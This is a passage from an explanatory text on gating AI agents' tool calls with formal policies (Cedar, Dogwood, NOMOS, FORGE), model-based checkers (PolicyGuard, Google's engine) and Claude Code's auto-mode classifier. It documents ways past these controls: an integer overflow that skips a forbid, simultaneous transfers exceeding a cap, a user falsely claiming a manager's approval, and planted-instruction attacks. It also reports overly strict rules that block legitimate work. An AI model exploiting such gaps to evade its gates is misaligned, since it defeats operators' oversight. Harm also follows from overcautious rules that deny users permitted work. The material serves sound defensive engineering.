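If an engineer can also write "bad" as a formula, they can check whether the policies ever allow something bad by looking for a request r that makes both allow(r) and bad(r) true. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula about numbers, text and sets, can do this. If it finds such values, they make up a concrete bad request that the policies allow. If it proves that none exist, the policies never allow a bad request.

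AWS gives several examples from its product for checking agents' tool calls. In one, a permit covers refunds of up to $1,000 for customers whose tier is Gold and whose tier is Platinum. The author meant "or". As a formula, the policy requires

tier = Gold and tier = Platinum and amount ≤ 1000.

One attribute can't have two values, so the solver finds no request that satisfies the formula, and the tool reports that the permit never allows anything. Another permit has the opposite fault. It covers bulk discounts when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is always true, so its remaining test of the customer's tier has no effect.

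Policies that are sensible on their own can also cancel each other. In a second AWS example, a permit allows Gold customers refunds below $100, while a forbid blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. A refund that gets past both would have to satisfy

tier = Gold and amount < 100 and not (tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500).

Any amount below 100 is also below 500, so the part in brackets is true whenever the first two tests are. No refund qualifies, and the permit has no effect. Whoever wrote the forbid policy may have meant refunds above $500. The solver can show that the two policies conflict, but someone who knows the refund terms has to say which is wrong.

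The third check compares two versions of a policy. The old version in AWS's example permits a bulk discount on 50 or more items unless the order includes a limited edition. An editor adds a condition, so that the exception now applies only if the order includes a limited edition and the quantity is above 200. More conditions look stricter, but this one narrows an exception, and a narrower exception blocks less. The solver searches for a request that the new version allows and the old one denied:

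quantity ≥ 50, limited edition, and quantity ≤ 200.

Only the new version allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items. The tool finds no requests that only the old version allowed. It therefore labels the change "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, whose policy the editor didn't change. A reviewer who sees the 73-item order can decide at once whether the company wants to discount those items.

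AWS checks policies for contradictions and conflicts when someone attaches them to the gateway, which enforces them. If the analysis finds an error, the gateway rejects the policies and returns a description of the problem. The same analysis helps when a language model drafts the policies from ordinary text. AWS also uses the policies to remove tools from the agent's list if the policies would always deny them.

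The shop can write its own check for clause 1, searching for a request with no negative amounts in which a single payment above $100 goes through without a manager's approval and doesn't return a duplicate charge. Such a request exists, because Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and gives an error when a sum is too large to fit. If the order already has one cent paid back and the agent proposes a refund of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 cents, the addition in the forbid fails, so Cedar ignores the forbid and the permit allows the refund. No payment provider would pay a refund that large, about $92 quadrillion, but few reviewers would have spotted the gap by reading the policy. An extra forbid that compares the single payment directly with $100 closes the gap because it needs no addition, and a second search finds no such request.

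### From Margrave to Cedar

Kathi Fisler and colleagues published Margrave, an early tool of this kind, in 2005. It turned XACML policies into decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that end in a verdict. Combining the diagrams of two versions of a policy shows every kind of request whose verdict has changed, for example from Deny to Permit. Cutler and colleagues note that Margrave handles only a limited part of XACML. They add that a later tool by Hughes and Bultan translated a different part into logic, but could miss real problems and report false ones.

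AWS then applied the idea to its own cloud. Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translates the policies that govern access to customers' AWS accounts into formulas for a solver. It can check, for example, whether a stranger could read the files in a storage folder. Zelkova's designers had to work with an existing policy language, whereas Cedar's designers chose their language's features partly so that a solver could handle all of it.

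Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that a matching forbid always leads to denial and that Cedar never allows a request without a matching permit. They also proved that a policy that passes the validator cannot fail on a wrong type or a missing attribute, as long as the request and the data fit the schema. Working on these proofs revealed several bugs in the design.

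The other result is that the translation into formulas is sound (if the solver finds no difference between two policies, there is none) and complete (any difference it reports is real). In 2024 the proof was on paper and a Lean version was under way.

False alarms are hard to avoid because a solver may consider situations that can't occur. Suppose a policy checks whether team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Real teams never nest in a circle, but a solver that hasn't been given this fact will treat it as possible. Engineers could state the fact for all teams, but formulas that cover every possible object of some kind can leave the solver running without an answer. Because Cedar has no loops, each policy mentions only a fixed, finite set of teams, people and records. The translation states the fact only for those, and Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough.

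The production program is written in Rust, so the Lean proofs do not cover it directly. The developers run the Rust program and the Lean model on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. By 2024, this had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs. Cedar users therefore rely on proofs about the design and on heavy testing of the code.

Cutler and colleagues compared the speed of Cedar with that of two other open-source languages, OpenFGA and Rego, on three sample applications. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, though most of the researchers worked at AWS and the timings exclude fetching the data. In a document-sharing example, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the application grew, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5. The difference matters little for an agent, because a language model takes far longer than any of these times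 to propose the call. The time for analysis is more useful. Checking whether a rewritten set of policies was equivalent to the original took 75.1 milliseconds on average, so an engineer can run the check after every edit.

### What a more expressive language costs

Rego gives policy authors more freedom than Cedar does. It is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used decision point, and descends from the database query language Datalog. Its users can define their own hierarchies, such as teams within teams, and their own ways of combining verdicts. But Cutler and colleagues expect that a checker like Cedar's would be hard to build for Rego, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of Datalog programs. Rego also has no built-in notion of allow or deny, so each author has to define one and readers have to work out what it means.

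Some of AWS's competitors also want policies they can analyse. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, which confines agents to a sandbox. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, lists decidable policy comparison among the reasons, meaning that some procedure for comparing policies always finishes with a correct yes or no.

Cedar's most serious restriction for agents is that it evaluates each call alone, while many clauses concern a series of calls, such as "get approval first" or "send nothing outside after opening a confidential file". Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar for such clauses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that a policy can contain a "when temporal" part, which refers to a log of the agent's earlier calls and their outcomes. This part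 can check whether something happened within a period of time, how often it happened, with how many different values, or what the amounts add up to. The interpreter computes the answer from the log and adds it to the request's context, and Cedar then decides as usual. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for the product that uses Dogwood, gives an example of a permit for selling shares that applies only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the past hour. The permit doesn't use up the approval, so one approval covers any number of identical sales within the hour. Limiting each approval to one sale requires adding a count. A shop could write a manager's approval of a refund in the same way.

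Dogwood treats a call's request and its response as separate events, which are easy to confuse. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the policy adds up responses, the total is still zero when each transfer arrives, because none has finished. The gateway allows all three, and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word makes the policy add up requests instead. The running total, including the transfer under review, is then $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, so the gateway denies the third transfer and $4,000 leaves the account.

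Counting requests has a smaller fault, which is that a transfer the bank rejects can still use up part of the limit. For a spending cap, this error is usually preferable.

The shop's Cedar version of clause 1 can fail in the same way. If the agent proposes two $70 refunds on order 17 at once, both checks may read a total of zero from the order database, and both refunds go through. Again, the fix is for the database to reserve each amount when the request arrives and release it if the payment fails.

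Dogwood would also be a poor place to keep that total. AWS limits the history to one session, so a new session starts a new count, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. The time window can't exceed 24 hours. If Ana gets $70 back on Monday and asks for another $70 in a new conversation on Tuesday, the count starts again from zero. Dogwood suits clauses about a single task, such as the sequence of steps in a conversation, but a limit on an order should be kept with the order's record.

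The larger drawback is that Cedar's analysis tools can't handle policies with temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, the Dogwood team gives this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Evaluation may also slow down as the log grows, and the log needs authenticated events and reliable timestamps to be trustworthy. A team that wants proofs about its most dangerous calls should keep those policies in plain Cedar wherever a single request contains enough information to evaluate them, and use Dogwood for the rest.

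AWS is trying to recover some of what was lost. In December 2026 it released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts, checks and enforces rules for agents. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that a solver searches the possible orders of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and that the rules may depend on earlier steps. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, which for the shop would include reading customer records and emailing outsiders. Dickson adds that some questions get no conclusive answer, so users of the richer rules can't count on the yes or no that Cedar's analysis is designed to give.

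### What a proof leaves open

These proofs apply only to the formal text, which can differ from what its author meant. If the engineer who wrote clause 1 had listed only the refund action and forgotten store credit, the solver would still correctly prove that no refund above $100 goes through without approval. Catching the gap requires a check that covers store credit, and a person who forgot it when writing the policy may well forget it when writing the check.

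The three AWS checks don't need such a question, because they look for faults that are suspicious in any policy. They miss rules that are coherent but wrong. For example, the rule that Yu and colleagues' compiler got backwards banned requests for payment on overdue bills. It doesn't contradict itself, and it permits payment requests whenever no bill is overdue, so a search for policies that can never allow anything would not flag it.

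A proof also takes the facts in a request as given. The solver tries both values of "approved", but it cannot check whether a manager made the entry in the register. Dickson lists similar limits in AWS's own documentation for Greenlight. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools return accurate reports of what they did, so the proof doesn't rule out an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover other spellings. Dickson says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

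Someone who knows the policy but can't read Cedar can still help with that last question, because a solver's output includes example requests. The shop's engineer could use the solver to find one payment above $100 that the rules allow, such as $140 for a duplicate charge, and one below $100 that they deny, such as a $20 voucher on an order for which the shop has already paid back $90. A manager can say whether each verdict is right without looking at the code. If the manager objects to either one, the formal text doesn't match the written clause.

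## Translating a written policy into formal rules

Someone has to translate the manager's sentence into the Cedar policy, and a real policy may run to hundreds of lines. Researchers and vendors now use a language model for most of this work. The model reads the document once, before the agent is deployed, and drafts rules that a program then applies to every call. A mistake in the draft does more harm than one wrong verdict because the program repeats it whenever the rule applies, so most of the engineering goes into checking the draft.

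### What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test called mutual entailment. The written policy N and the formal policy P must give the same decision in every situation that the deployed system can reach. For a state s of the shop's systems and a proposed call c, this means

N(s, c) = P(s, c) for every reachable s and every c.

A translation that fails this test produces false negatives, false positives or both.

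The redrafted clause 1 comes close to being checkable in this way, because N gives a definite answer for nearly every amount and register entry. A manager could work through the awkward cases, such as exactly $100, a duplicate charge, or an approval that belongs to a different order, and compare each answer with the program's verdict. Clause 3 gives no definite answer for the neighbour who wants Ana's phone number. P must return allow or deny, but N returns neither until somebody decides what is reasonably necessary, so P's verdict cannot yet be checked.

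The paper argues that natural language is ambiguous at every level, so any automatic procedure that judges whether a text and a formal policy agree will be right only some of the time. It suggests three weaker goals, all open research problems. The first is to define terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted" beforehand, because the comparison isn't well posed without definitions. The second is to restrict how people write the policy, or which parts of the formal language a translator may use, enough to make the comparison reliable. The third is to build a translator with a known limit on how far its output can differ from the text.

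### From the document to draft rules

NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' compiler, first uses an ordinary program to split the document into clauses and record the section each came from. Real policies complicate this because they mix limits with working instructions. The retail policy that Yu and colleagues used, for example, instructs staff to collect all the items a customer wants to change before calling the tool, and the compiler turned that instruction into a rule as well.

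The next step is to link the words of each clause to tools and their arguments. In clause 1, "refunds, credit and vouchers" must map to three tools, even if the voucher tool is named issue_goodwill. "On any one order" must map to a running total in the order database, because the tool call contains only the new amount.

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) tested how well models link passages of an airline's policy to the 14 tools its agent can use. One researcher made the links by hand, two others reviewed them, and the team compared them with the output of several models. GPT-4o did best overall. It found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it chose were relevant. The team cares more about the 77%, because an expert can easily remove an irrelevant passage but finds it harder to spot a missing one. When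 they added irrelevant text to the policy, a combined score of 0.80 fell to between 0.65 and 0.73. Newer models probably do better, but any passage they miss will still go unenforced.

The model then drafts the rules within limits set by NOMOS. For each domain, a person prepares a vocabulary of named conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the code that evaluates each one. Two tables list which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads. The model can only write "block when" followed by one of these conditions, and name the tools to block. A program determines from the condition whether the resulting rule is a precondition or a prohibition. In an earlier version that let the model write more freely, some rules were reversed and blocked the case that the clause permitted.

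The model writes five drafts, and the compiler keeps a candidate only if most of them contain it. The vocabulary keeps the output consistent but limits what the compiler can enforce. With the conditions written for a banking assistant, NOMOS could not express a rule about links in chat messages, so the team had to add conditions by hand.

### Defects a program can find

Yu and colleagues compiled two policies from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that must follow an airline's or a retailer's written rules. A fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of the airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of the retail candidates (13.2%), which named real tools but had structural defects that kept them from working as written.

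The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, using their email, or their name and postcode, to look them up. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The compiler detected that the rule blocked the only tools that could satisfy it and removed those two from the list of blocked tools.

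| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Login needed before login | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a tool that only reads | A customer's "yes" needed to look up a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | A login rule where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
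| The rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule attached to everything | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |

All these checks compare names in the rule with the published list of tools and arguments, so they take milliseconds and need neither a solver nor another model. After the compiler also merged duplicates and dropped candidate rules without a majority, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

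To test the checks, Yu and colleagues ran the extraction again, froze the candidates, and switched all the checks off. The compiler then produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3, respectively, could never work. A stronger, frontier model still made errors. Six of the 91 airline candidates it drafted read arguments that their tools don't have. One of its finished rules would have permanently blocked all 14 tools because it required a login, and the airline system has no login tool. NOMOS dropped that rule when it loaded the file.

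The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and it loaded without any error or warning.

They also don't compare a rule's meaning with the clause it came from. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but elsewhere it allows those passengers to upgrade their cabin if the flights stay the same. One tool makes both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic economy booking, so it refuses legitimate upgrades. The team had also written a reference set of airline rules by hand. On recorded calls, the reference rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, but they contained the same mistake about upgrades. The team found the mistake when another model read the full policy and identified those refusals as wrong.

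A different translation of the same policy avoids the mistake. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, first released as PCAS, which enforces rules written in Datalog. Its rule for basic economy also checks whether the flights are changing, so it allows an upgrade that keeps the same flights.

### Replaying the rules on old conversations

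Before the rules go live, NOMOS tests them on recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a gate. It counts how many calls each rule would have refused in the conversations that ended well. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool, the compiler flags that rule-tool pair for repair.

This is how Yu and colleagues caught the telecom rule that banned payment requests on overdue bills. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Only its use on payment requests was wrong, so deleting the whole rule would also have removed a sensible restriction.

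No airline or retail rule would have refused as many as 90% of the calls to any one tool. The highest share was for the airline's booking tool, where the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 calls. Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. The replay overstates the harm, because in live use the agent can ask the customer again after a refusal, while a recording continues as before. The benchmark's scoring can also miss a forbidden call in a conversation that ends well, and refusing that call is correct.

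A larger problem with the replay is that it detects only rules that refuse too much, so a rule that never refuses anything passes. If the shop's compiler left vouchers out of clause 1, a replay of last year's conversations would show no problem. To catch that omission, the shop needs some recorded calls that it knows to be forbidden.

### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues then ran the agent live, with and without the compiled rules as a gate on its calls. They counted violations using their hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, because any call that passed the gate would already comply with the compiled rules. Without the gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, compared with 2.6% of those that passed the gate. For the retailer, the figure fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

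The size of the fall depends partly on how one reads a sentence about confirmation. Both policies require the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before it updates the database. The figures above assume that every change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline rate is 2.6% instead of 36.8%, and the retail rate is 5.3% instead of 13.6%. Palumbo and colleagues read the airline's sentence even more loosely. Their rule accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. A program can enforce any of these readings exactly. The strictest reading fits the written sentence best, but the sentence doesn't rule out the others clearly enough to count them as translation errors.

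The rates also cover only encoded clauses. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one about where a refund may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. The compiler drew candidate rules from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. If both the compiler and the person writing the reference set missed a clause, it was not enforced and its violations were not counted.

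Blocking this many calls did not stop the agent from completing tasks. With the gate, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on the retail tasks, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353, but most of the missing changes were violations, and in this benchmark a forbidden change usually makes the task fail anyway. The same ten airline rules also cut the violation rate of a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9% to 7.1%.

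NOMOS is proprietary, and the company behind it has not released the code. The company has published the enforced rules and the reference sets, so outsiders can inspect the translation but can't rerun the compiler.

### What the rules cost in legitimate work

The cost is much higher in some jobs than in others. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the team wrote a page for each of its four settings and compiled those. By the benchmark's own count, 5 of 1,093 attacks succeeded with the rules in force, compared with about a quarter without them. The team then ran the same tasks with no attack present:

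| Setting | Tasks completed without rules | With rules | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |

Most of the loss comes from one kind of rule, which lets the agent write only to people, addresses and links that the user has named. The banking version also accepts anyone in the account's payment history, and banking users have mostly either named the person they want to pay or paid them before. On Slack, a user might ask for a summary of an article Bob posted, when the link appears only in Bob's message. A planted link also appears only in a message, so the rule blocks both. The travel and banking losses are based on 20 and 16 tasks respectively and could be due to chance, but the other two losses are too large for that.

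The travel figure is also low partly because the compiler mistranslated a clause. The travel policy requires that the user requested a calendar event's title and participants, but the compiled rule checks only that the user asked for some change. When the team compiled the same page of text again, the model produced the stricter condition, so the two sets of rules allow different things.

A rule like the Slack one would hurt the shop badly, because Ana never names the courier who will deliver her new grinder, and the agent has to find the courier in the order record. The shop could also accept recipients from that record, provided that outsiders can't write to it. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to test a similar policy that accepts destinations from the user's request or from records the operator maintains. It cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut completed tasks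 from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material, the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. The written clause doesn't specify which policy to prefer, so somebody at the shop has to choose.

### Checking the meaning as well as the form

FORGE's translation starts with an off-the-shelf model, and Palumbo and colleagues say this step carries no formal guarantee. They check the result for requirements in the text that have no rule (a coverage check) and for rules that the text doesn't justify (a faithfulness check, called an entailment check in earlier descriptions). These correspond to the two ways a translation can fail the agreement test, since a missing prohibition lets forbidden calls through and an invented one blocks permitted calls. If a check fails, the model may have made a mistake or the policy itself may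 be ambiguous, and a person has to find out which.

Even careful translators leave out parts of a policy. Both τ²-bench policies tell the agent to make only one tool call at a time. FORGE's rules don't enforce this limit, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, and the benchmark doesn't score it. About a third of the airline agents' tool-calling turns contained more than one call, with or without FORGE. Success across three frontier models still rose with FORGE, from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. These figures measure how well the agents worked under the finished rules, but the paper doesn't count how often the translator made mistakes.

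In AWS's drafting loop, a model turns an administrator's description into Cedar, and a program derives a schema from the tool descriptions and validates the draft against it. Cedar's analysis then uses a solver to check the draft for logical faults, and the errors guide the corrections. AWS says the loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures. A rule that is logically consistent but misstates the original policy would still pass these checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) therefore adds a second model that compares the Cedar rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric.

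Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier research team had written the policy and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar version, which blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. They attribute the high block rates to covering more of the policy than the earlier team did. That may be right, but rules that forbade all writes would have blocked all 358 runs. The study measured coverage but not whether agents could still do useful work, so it can't show whether the high rates come from broader coverage or from overly strict rules. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a write. Recorded runs without those steps fail both rules, whatever the agent was writing.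 The result would have been easier to interpret if the study had used only runs that ended well, as NOMOS does.

The comparison with the earlier team also calls for caution because some of the Cedar rules came from that team's code, not from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues had another model transcribe the code. They do acknowledge the danger of overblocking, and warn that developers who find the rules too restrictive will switch the protection off.

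Zwerdling and colleagues check translations with software tests. For each clause, a model writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't, and the system turns these into tests. A model then writes Python code for the gate and revises it until the tests pass or the attempts run out. The tests can miss a misreading of the policy because they come from the same reading as the code. If the model wrongly applies a $100 limit to each payment, it will write tests for single payments, and code with the same mistake will pass them all.

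One of the researchers wrote an independent set of 61 tests by hand. The best code passed 82% of them on average when it started from the human-made links between clauses and tools, and 75% when it started from the model's own links. Many of the failures were on permitted requests, because errors in the code stopped it from finishing, whatever the request. Even so, the gate raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden.

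Zwerdling and colleagues describe gates that can consult the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the generated code has no access to the chat history. The code therefore can't enforce a clause such as "get the customer's consent first". Developers can already use the software through Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, which generates the code from a written policy and reuses it on later runs.

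### What translation does to clause 3

Suppose the shop gives a compiler the original sentence of clause 3, with its "only where reasonably necessary", and leaves out the privacy officer's rules about couriers and card numbers. No field records necessity, so the model writes a list that a program can test:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"sharePersonalData",
  resource is Order
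)
when {
  resource.buyer == principal &&
  ["courier", "repairFirm"].contains(context.recipientType) &&
  ["name", "address", "phone"].containsAll(context.fields)
};
```

This policy would pass almost every check described so far. The tool and its arguments exist, the conditions don't contradict each other, and clause 3 now has a rule. A replay would probably find little wrong, because 45 of the 50 daily requests concern couriers. But the written clause mentions neither couriers nor repair firms. On another run the model might list insurers instead of repair firms, and that version would pass too. A faithfulness check could reasonably accept both, since a person could defend either list as a reading of "reasonably necessary". A majority vote over five drafts would pick the list the model writes most often, which isn't evidence of what the shop wants.

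So the translator has made policy, because the shop had not decided whether repair firms may have customers' phone numbers and now has a rule that allows it. In Kaplow's terms, the model has turned a standard into a rule, though it has no authority to decide the rule's content. The list also settles cases that nobody considered. For example, the neighbour who has Ana's parcel can't get her number, because the list doesn't include neighbours.

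The best reply is that the written list at least makes the choice visible. Before the agent sends anyone's data, the privacy officer can read the list in a minute, strike out the repair firms and add insurers. A model that interprets clause 3 call by call has to make the same choices, but they are spread over thousands of verdicts, and nobody approves them in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a similar case for explicit policies in general, because people can explain a policy's decisions by pointing to its stated rules.

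This is a good reply if somebody with authority reads the list. Review is better at catching errors in the list than omissions from it, since a reviewer sees "repairFirm" on the page but may not notice that "neighbour" is missing. The shop can find omissions by keeping two of the model's drafts and using Cedar's analysis to search for requests on which they differ. If one draft lets an insurer have Ana's address and the other doesn't, the privacy officer has found a question that clause 3 leaves open. The answer should go into the written policy as well as the code, because staff and customers read the policy.

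The shop could also leave untranslated the part of clause 3 that the privacy officer's two rules don't cover. In FORGE, a rule can call a language model to evaluate one of its conditions. Palumbo and colleagues use this for an assistant that keeps private and work matters in separate agents. Under one rule, the private agent may tell a manager when its owner, Alex, is free but not why he is busy. In their example, the agent's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. The model called by the rule detected these details, and the second reply gave only days and times. Palumbo and colleagues stress that such a check is probabilistic and that a single miss is a breach of privacy.

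## Having a model apply the text to each action

The shop could also leave clause 3 in English and have a model interpreter read it whenever the agent proposes to share personal data. Google sells a general product of this kind, and Anthropic and OpenAI use similar checks on their programming agents, so there are now figures from real use. An interpreter is worth its extra cost and errors only if it gives good verdicts in cases that a program can't decide.

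### The case for interpretation

Suppose a repair firm asks for Ana's phone number. Sharing the number is reasonably necessary if the firm is collecting the grinder from her home, because the driver may need to ring her, but not if she is posting the grinder. An interpreter can tell from the conversation which case applies. A program would need a field for the collection method, and another for whatever matters in the next case.

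An interpreter can also handle requests that nobody planned for. The list a compiler might write for clause 3 refuses the neighbour who has Ana's parcel because it has no entry for neighbours. A model reading the clause might refuse too, but for the better reason that the shop can pass the neighbour's message to Ana. If Ana had already written that she was happy for the neighbour to ring her, the model could allow the disclosure.

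The third advantage is that an interpreter can compare a call with what the user wanted. If Ana asks where her parcel is and the agent proposes to cancel order 17, the call breaks none of the three clauses. The order is hers, no payment exceeds $100, and no outsider receives anything, so the mistake can be detected only by comparing the call with her message.

*PolicyGuard* supports part of this case with a proof. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies given both. A check that receives only A has to give the same answer after every history. Compared with the best check that also receives H, its expected squared error is larger by

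E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

which is the average amount by which the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same call. Suppose half of all bookings follow a customer's "yes", half don't, and the calls look identical. Then p is 1 or 0 with equal frequency, the variance is 1/4, and a check that sees only the call gets half its verdicts wrong. By the paper's count, 29 of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

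The proof shows that a decision point needs the history, but not that it needs a model. FORGE's Datalog rules can also search the conversation. According to *PolicyGuard*, FORGE's published airline rules do this by looking for listed keywords, so they can miss a "yes" that is phrased differently. A model is most useful when the deciding fact exists only in free text and people can express it in many ways, as when a user agrees by saying "go on then".

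### Google's semantic governance

In Google Cloud's product, an administrator writes a constraint in plain English and attaches it to one tool or to the whole agent. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response, identifies the agent from its token and looks up the constraints that apply. It then sends the case to the policy engine, which makes a decision based on the user's current request, the constraints, the list of tools with their descriptions, the chat history and the proposed call.

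A language model in the engine then makes two checks. The first compares the call with the user's request. If someone asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent proposes to send an email, the call fails this check. The second compares the call with the constraints. The call must pass both checks, although an administrator can turn the first one off. If the verdict is deny, the engine sends the agent a message giving the reason in place of the call. The engine has no verdict that refers a call to a person, so an organization that wants human review has to build that step itself.

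Because the engine applies the constraint as written, it can't repeat a compiler's mistake of inventing a list of permitted recipients. But a solver can't search the constraint for bad requests that it allows, so the shop can only try cases and look at the verdicts. Google provides a dry-run mode for this, which evaluates real calls without blocking any.

The engine relies on the tool descriptions as well as the constraint. Google Cloud cuts any tool function's description that runs over 750 characters and logs a message when it does. If the shop describes its repair-booking function in 900 characters and mentions only in the last line that the function emails the customer's address to the firm, the engine doesn't receive that line.

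The same guidance advises administrators to avoid vague words, because a model does better with hard numbers. One of its examples of an ineffective constraint tells the agent to keep a server running for "a reasonable amount of time". The recommended version names two permitted regions, bans two types of server and sets a maximum of 72 hours. Another recommended constraint, for customer service, limits account credits to $50 per interaction.

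This is good advice, but it removes much of the reason for using a model, because an engineer could write the server limits in Cedar. In Kaplow's terms, Google is telling its customers to turn their standards into rules. A model is still more convenient, since an administrator can change a sentence without an engineer, and it also checks the user's intent. The advice doesn't help with the five requests a day that the shop left under "reasonably necessary", because no numeric limit would decide them.

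### When a user vouches for a manager

In an example from Google's guidance, a constraint much like clause 1 bars an agent from starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. A user asks the agent to start one, and the engine denies the call because it finds no approval in the conversation. The user then writes that their manager, a vice-president, has approved the $50,000 budget, and gives the manager's email address. The agent proposes the call again with that address as an argument, and the engine allows it because the conversation now documents an approval, even though nobody has asked the vice-president.

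This may be acceptable for an employee. The company knows who made the statement, has a record of it, and can discipline someone who lied. A customer who wants $140 back has much less to lose. If the shop copied this design, Ana could write "J. Park has approved it" and get her refund.

One version of PolicyGuard's prompt tells the model to trust only values that tool results confirm. *PolicyGuard* also tested false claims of a supervisor's approval on 24 airline tasks that the agent should have refused. Without the false claims, the main version of the verifier got all 24 tasks right in all four attempts. With them, it got 21 right in all four. The agent without a verifier got 18 right in all four attempts, with or without the false claims. The verifier clearly helps, but it can't replace the approval register for clause 1.

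### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of the requests, and over time many stopped paying attention to what they were approving. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as an alternative, in which a model makes most of these decisions. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

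Fixed rules apply first. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks an action before any model evaluates it, and an "ask" rule always triggers a request for approval. Actions that only read or search go through without a model call, and so do edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and reverse later. A user's own allow rules also apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the model interpreter, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

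The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

Most of the prompt is a fixed template, which explains how to work out what a command really does and how to tell whether the user authorised it. The template also has slots that an organisation can edit, all written in ordinary prose. At launch there were three: what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic has since split the block rules into hard ones, which nothing overrides, and soft ones, which a listed exception or the user's explicit request can override. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history,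 but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

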